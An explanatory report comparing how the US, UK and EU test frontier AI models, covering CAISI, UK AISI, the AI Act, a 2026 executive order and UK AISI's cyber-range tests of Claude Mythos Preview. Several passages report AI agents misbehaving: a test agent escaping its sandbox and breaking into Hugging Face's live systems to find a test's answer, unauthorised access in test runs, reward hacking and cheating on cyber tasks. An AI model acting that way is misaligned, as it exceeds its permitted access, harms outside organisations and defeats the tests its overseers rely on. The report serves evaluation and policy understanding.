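# Frontier AI evaluations in the US, the UK and the EU: voluntary tests, legal duties and mutual recognition

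## The three testing regimes and the terms they use

A frontier AI evaluation tests an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The term "frontier model" has no fixed technical boundary. Evaluators give the model tasks and record what it does, to find out whether it could cause serious harm by itself or help somebody else do so. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

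Governments have also taken part since 2023. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. CAISI and UK AISI test companies' unreleased models by voluntary agreement, while the AI Office enforces legal duties. The Act requires developers to evaluate any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself.

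### What an evaluation measures

Evaluators first choose a risk to test for. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the three examples in its mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In a cyber evaluation, the model typically has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Biological and chemical evaluations often measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. The method for measuring uplift is still unsettled. CAISI released a first public draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February.

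A further risk area, loss of control, covers AI systems that act outside the limits their developers or users have set. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. During an OpenAI test of hacking skill, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps) used an unknown software flaw to get out of its closed test environment. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the solution to the test. The article also reports that Anthropic afterwards reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Because a test of hacking skill also produced evidence about loss of control, the risk areas overlap more than their definitions suggest.

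Evaluators also choose between testing capabilities and testing safeguards. A capability test measures what the model can do when nothing restricts it. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the model's protections, which include its training to refuse dangerous requests and any filters the developer adds. Evaluators often test safeguards by "red-teaming", which means trying to defeat them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions.

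Capability tests and safeguard tests call for different versions of the model. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator learns nothing about whether it could. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). A safeguard test needs the version that customers will use, including its filters.

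Two UK AISI tests show the difference between findings about safeguards and findings about capability. In a 2026 opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández recalls that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons. This was a finding about safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities before release. When UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. That finding concerns capability, so it remains true whatever filters are added. Saying only that a government "tested the model" therefore leaves out which version it tested and for what.

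Even when the model version is fixed, results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed at the fiftieth, or once it has a code editor and a better prompt. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, described by Business Standard, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a conversation develops over many turns. Comparisons published by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026). Stopping a test early will therefore make a model appear safer than longer testing would.

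Scores can also be too high. Some models exploit loopholes in a test to score well without doing the task, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A statement such as "the model cannot do this" means only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and budget used in the test. Whether one government can rely on another's test depends a good deal on how fully the testers record those conditions.

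### The three bodies

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its reform and new name, which Carvao (2025) described as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". On 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 12 October Reuters, in a report carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its testing agreements predate the second name change and use the name CAISI. Its tasks have changed less than its name. The Commerce Department's 2025 list, as summarised by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows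 science policy, included security guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST's current page lists all three.

CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026; in Spanish, N+, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, 2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

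UK AISI also dates from 2023. The British government created it as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the first large AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Granados Hernández credits it with evaluations of more than 30 frontier models and lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release. She concedes that it has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. The institute publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing software. Granados Hernández argues that London is the best place for an independent appraisal. She wrote the piece as a Google Public Policy Fellow, so her praise deserves more caution than the facts she reports about the agreements.

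The AI Office is younger than CAISI and UK AISI. The Commission set it up in early 2024, and its name has not changed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts the EU among 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, but unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission can impose penalties. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for the Commission's own tests and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing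 Act*.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the link his remarks made to concrete incidents as new.

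### The regimes side by side

The American column of the table below covers CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order provides for classified tests of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for early government access to the strongest models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing work. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how closely the order and CAISI's agreements fit together.

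| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with CAISI; voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary agreements with UK AISI | AI Act: a duty on the developer to evaluate, and a power for the Commission to evaluate (Article 92) |
| Who runs the test | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies; security agencies for classified cyber tests | UK AISI | The developer, for its own duty; the Commission or experts it appoints, for the Commission's test |
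| When | Before and after release; under the order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Mainly before release | Commission tests possible since 2 August 2026; Hardwareluxx reports a dispute over whether the Act covers tests before a model's launch |
| Model version | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST | The version the developer agrees to share | The version and components the Commission specifies, up to the model's weights and the access that employees have |
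| What happens to the result | Feedback to the developer and within government; public reports had stopped by August 2026, according to N+ | The developer can fix weaknesses; UK AISI publishes some results | The Commission can demand risk reduction, restrict or recall the model, or open proceedings for a fine |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | A fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan |

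"None" in the bottom row means no legal penalty. A company that refused testing by CAISI or UK AISI might still damage its reputation or lose government contracts.

### Four things that people call an evaluation

Much confusion about these regimes comes from using one word for a government's own test, a developer's legal duty to evaluate, a third-party evaluation, and certification.

In a government's own test, public employees or people acting for them examine the model. They may not need the developer's consent. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and test it.

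A government can legally require a developer to evaluate its model without accessing the model. The AI Act contains such a duty. Article 92 also empowers the Commission to conduct its own evaluation, even if the developer has already done one.

Third-party evaluation is testing by someone other than the developer or the state. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models could replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research in London looks for deception and scheming. Officials do not always distinguish this from the developer's duty to evaluate. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges makers of very capable models to use external experts. Her summary goes further than the Act's wording, which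 obliges the developer to evaluate but allows it to do so in-house.

The categories also overlap when the Commission hires outside experts. An expert who works for the Commission under Article 92 takes part in a government test, regardless of their usual employer. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider, among other things, any contracts the expert has had with the model's developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluation firms that depend on developers' contracts may therefore find it difficult to work for the Commission as well.

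A certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a model meets a set standard. No body in the three regimes issues one for frontier models. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits and third-party evaluations, but Crowell & Moring describe it as a voluntary commitment, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". When a company announces that CAISI or UK AISI has tested its model, it is reporting that a test took place, not that either body approved the model.

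### Selling in the EU and testing in the EU

Finally, people who say that a model "has to be tested for Europe" may mean either of two duties. A law can require whoever offers the model on the EU market to have evaluated it, wherever the computers and evaluators are. A law could also require the testing itself to happen on EU soil. Suppose a company trains and tests a model in California and sells access to customers in Germany. Under the first duty alone, it could in principle run its tests once in California and report the results to Brussels. Under the second, it would have to move the tests to the EU or repeat them there.

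When the Act begins to apply, and which effects trigger it, are separate questions from where an evaluation must take place, though they are easily confused. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the text on SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act covered the July incident at all. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

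For a model on sale in the EU, the territorial questions are whether EU law specifies where the developer must carry out its evaluation and whether it specifies where the Commission must carry out its own.

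## How the US government tests models before release

No US federal law requires developers to let anyone test a model before release, although some state laws impose duties on them. The federal government therefore needs a developer's consent to access an unreleased model. CAISI, the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department, has obtained that consent through agreements with individual companies since 2024. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate programme, led by security agencies, for models with strong hacking skills. Officials have disagreed about how this programme fits with CAISI's work and who should do the testing.

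### The agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. NIST said in its announcement of 5 May 2026 that the new terms reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, but it did not list what had changed.

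The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations also comes from that announcement, and includes evaluations of advanced models that the developers had not yet released. Because the figure counts evaluations rather than models, and seems to include tests run after release, it doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release.

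Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May the link showed an error message, and it later led to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A month later, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed people who said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. Neither outlet reported that the agreements had ended. NIST had also sent the announcement as an e-mail bulletin.

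### From agreement to result

CAISI tests models under memorandums with their developers. These agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST summarised them in its announcement but did not include their text. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing, so a developer should in principle deal with one office.

The developer then supplies the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. This version is more dangerous than the finished product because it answers requests the product would refuse. The developer has to trust CAISI to keep it secure and to keep confidential any information about a product that competitors have not yet seen. NIST did not specify in its announcement whether CAISI normally receives a copy of the model or connects to the developer's computers.

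CAISI's staff may test the model together with evaluators from other parts of the government. These evaluators share their feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This matters because an agency that knows how a particular weapon works, or which flaws exist in a military network, can write much harder questions than a civilian tester could, but can't show them to people without a security clearance.

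DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is an example of the tools involved. Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, built it under a partnership with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and are deliberately ambiguous, so that either a chemist with honest intentions or someone making a weapon might ask them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. The same questions therefore test both a model's capability in chemistry and its safeguards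 (when it refuses to answer).

After a test, the developer gets feedback and may use it to improve the product. NIST calls such improvements voluntary, so CAISI can recommend fixes but cannot order them. Government agencies learn from the tests what the model can do and how American models compare with foreign ones. CAISI has run some tests jointly with UK AISI, so the UK government also has the findings from those tests.

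CAISI used to share some results with the public as well. In June 2026, however, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing internally. Members of Congress began asking about the silence in August, and the reports had still not resumed in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some work on methods is still made public, including Scale's DualChem and the draft guidance on measuring uplift that CAISI released in November. Outsiders can therefore read how CAISI thinks a risk should be measured, but not its results for a particular unreleased model.

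### The executive order of June 2026

The order grew out of alarm about models that can carry out cyberattacks, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Much of it deals with defending government networks and finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3, which covers testing, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

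The definition is odd because nobody outside the process can apply it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. The definition is also narrow. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, and tests of its biological risk would still be left to CAISI's agreements.

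The White House gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar model.

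The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer gives selected companies access, which can be earlier than the public release. Suppose a developer wants to give a group of electricity companies access on 1 March 2027 and open the model to everyone on 1 April. The government's access could begin on 30 January, about two months before the public's. The developer could also agree to a shorter period, because 30 days is a maximum. The order has no rule about what happens when the period ends, so it does not require a report, a decision or the developer's agreement to fix anything.

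The length of the period was in dispute before the order appeared. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The final version came across as friendlier to business, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). BGR also considered it notable that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

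That addition gave CAISI's parent department a say, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA got the lead. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times, while companies including OpenAI argued in talks with the administration that CAISI should keep its power. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House forced out its director in April, days after he started, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director.

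The White House finalised the framework in August but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Taken literally, that ambition goes well beyond the order, which provides for access only to models above the cyber threshold. However, the NSA would have to examine many models to find out which ones exceed the threshold.

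### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 gave private auditors a role. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document with President Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, a company team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* also quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

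CAISI's evaluators test what a model can do, while the external auditor checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. An auditor might confirm that an alarm goes off whenever a model tries to leave its test environment, and still not know whether that model can write an effective computer worm. The accord therefore does not replace government testing, even if every company carries it out faithfully.

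It is hard to judge how independent the auditors will be. Each company hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single testing method. The signatories plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The companies may therefore play a large part in writing the rules for their own audits. AI companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them, according to AP.

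Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the first deadlines, which date from a meeting between officials and the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will implement their controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, which is a weaker promise than the others.

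The companies that signed the accord are not the same as those that let CAISI test their models. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither is among the five developers whose agreements NIST had announced by May. Because a company can join one American scheme and stay out of another, a general statement that "the US tests frontier models" leaves out which companies take part in which scheme.

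On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering whether to require companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the government adopts his suggestion, the accord's auditors, who now answer only to the companies, would become part of a system with some public supervision.

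### How voluntary the system is

A developer that refuses testing by CAISI or the NSA breaks no federal rule. CAISI cannot delay a release, whatever the testers find, because its agreements give it only access and a chance to comment, and the executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory preclearance.

Lawyers who advise technology companies doubt that the order's voluntary status settles the matter. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but highlights what it creates, including classified benchmarks and a review window before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that participation may become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) recommends that developers consider whether their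 release schedules should leave room for the 30 days of government access. Law firms have some interest in telling clients that a new order needs their attention, but the advice still matters, because a developer that schedules a month for government access loses that time whether or not the law requires it.

A developer that refuses testing would give up the chance to have people with classified knowledge find a dangerous capability before its customers or enemies do. It might also lose goodwill in an administration that can make life difficult for companies in other ways, as the US limit on foreign access to Anthropic's models suggests. But refusing also keeps the government from helping to decide who gets early access to the model. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for that choice. Analysts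 in the Hindustan Times report also saw a risk for companies that national security officials might judge a model dangerous and slow its deployment. Officials could hardly do so under the order alone, but a company would find it awkward to release a model soon after the NSA had called it dangerous.

Clayton described an incident involving Anthropic that gives some idea of how informal pressure works. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. This example concerns repairs after an incident, so it doesn't show that officials could stop a launch in the same way. There is even less evidence of how such pressure works in the testing programme itself. As long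 as the NSA does not name the participants, outsiders cannot identify a company that refused or find out what happened to it.

Some members of Congress want to require testing by law instead of persuading developers to take part. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but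 they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Unlike this bill, the current system has no duty to submit the model, no decision at the end of the review and no consequence for ignoring that decision. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and incoming committee chairs have promised more oversight of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any congressional effort on AI as still unclear.

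### Speed, trust and secrecy

Supporters of the voluntary approach emphasise speed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency was in charge. Kupor argues that an American slowdown would not stop rival countries from advancing. A voluntary programme can also start quickly. CAISI had its first agreements in August 2024, whereas a federal duty to submit models for testing still exists only in bills.

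Trust matters at least as much, because without it companies would have little reason to cooperate. A developer that shares an unreleased model without safeguards is handing over a trade secret that could also be dangerous, so the order makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange between companies and government, but companies are unlikely to be candid if every finding is made public. OpenAI, at least, seems satisfied with CAISI, because it has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

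Some secrecy also has a technical reason. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions without gaining the general skill. Scale therefore withheld DualChem's data. The same reasoning applies to the NSA's cyber benchmarks. A public threshold might also tempt a developer to tune its results to land just below it.

Critics mostly object that the government keeps the rules secret as well as the test questions. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), public-interest AI policy advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework and develop it openly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. AP compares AI with cars, for which federal researchers run crash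 tests, analyse the data and share it with the public.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell good tests from bad ones. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Without published reports, nobody outside the government can check whether CAISI or the NSA examines the agent's steps or only the outcome. A foreign regulator that wanted to rely on an American test would have the same difficulty unless the US government shared the details.

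The case for secrecy is convincing for test questions and unreleased products, but much weaker for the procedure. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens after a worrying result without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise along these lines. It criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and security agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers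 this manageable.

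## How the UK AI Security Institute tests a model

UK AISI has no statutory powers over developers, so like CAISI it needs their consent to examine an unreleased model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, gave it the task of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation, but not of regulating. It publishes far more than CAISI now does, including scores, methods and a detailed account of a serious incident in its own tests, so outsiders can follow its evaluations fairly closely.

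### Access by agreement

The institute arranges access with each company separately. UK AISI's updates include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards, announced in May 2026. In September 2025, UK AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can start with its likely weak points.

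UK AISI may receive a checkpoint, a saved copy from one stage of the model's development. As a "trusted testing partner", in the words of its *Incident Report*, it can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. In these cases, the results describe a version that customers cannot buy. After a test of GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI said that UK AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

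The institute can test models with open weights without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Voluntary access therefore matters most for the closed models of a few American companies, which are also the strongest models.

### From a few days to several weeks

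UK AISI set out its testing timetable in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Testing starts with automated evaluations, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as improving prompts, looking for new ways around the safeguards and doing some expert red-teaming. The most serious cases get several weeks of full red-teaming, and sometimes an uplift study with human participants. The institute called this a pilot and an ideal that it had not yet reached.

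The date of access limits which tests UK AISI can run. A developer that hands over a model two weeks before launch leaves time for the automated tests and perhaps a little manual work, but not for a study with people. UK AISI also acknowledged that if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the slower ones that might have found it.

The institute writes its tests in its Inspect software, which it released in April 2024. In a simple test, Inspect gives the model a question and passes the answer to a second language model, which grades it against a marking scheme written by experts. Human experts also grade some answers so that staff can compare their grades with the automatic ones. For tests of agents, Inspect supplies scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, work through many steps and recover from errors.

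Staff then compare the model's score with that of people doing the same task or of other leading models. They also work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, and this can include training it further for the task. They use separate tasks for this tuning and for the final test to avoid inflating the score. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

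### Where the findings go

UK AISI tells the developer about specific weaknesses, which the developer can fix before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. UK AISI doesn't certify the result, because it considers the science too young for an evaluator to give confident assurances that a system is safe.

Test results can circulate quickly within government. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had the findings of the December test before he spoke to a parliamentary committee about AI on 30 November, the day before they became public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, uses such results to advise businesses.

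UK AISI used to publish little about individual models. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, UK AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests, and in 2026 it published several results that named the models. These results don't always come out in time to inform decisions about using a model. UK AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model went on the market.

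### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI had tested it before deployment and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Staff began with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill. A real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can make later steps fail.

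UK AISI had therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

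The model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model and the next best performer, averaged 16 with the same number of attempts and the same budget.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs raised its average, accounting for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. For an attacker who can try again, an occasional complete success matters more than the average.

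Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By a standard statistical estimate, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 60%. The model was also still making progress as it approached the budget of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can take over such a network, but how often it would succeed remains uncertain.

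Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment, so the failure is almost no evidence of how skilled it is with industrial machinery.

### The follow-up in May

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two of ten in an earlier report described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

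With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on that range alone could be luck, but the success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. UK AISI concluded from this that a later version of the same model can change test results as much as a new release can. A government that tested one checkpoint of "Mythos" in early April had an out-of-date result within weeks.

The follow-up also showed how quickly the institute's tests become too easy. UK AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even under that cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Once a model gets full marks, the test can no longer measure how much better it is than the previous model, or whether the next model is better still.

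### What the simulated attack leaves unmeasured

Neither range had human defenders or the defensive software that many companies run, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In "The Last Ones", the attacker already had access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The test did not show how the model would perform with a skilled human directing it. It also did not examine Anthropic's safeguards, because it was a test of capability.

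Some successes may also come from cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which it defines as reaching the goal by a forbidden or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

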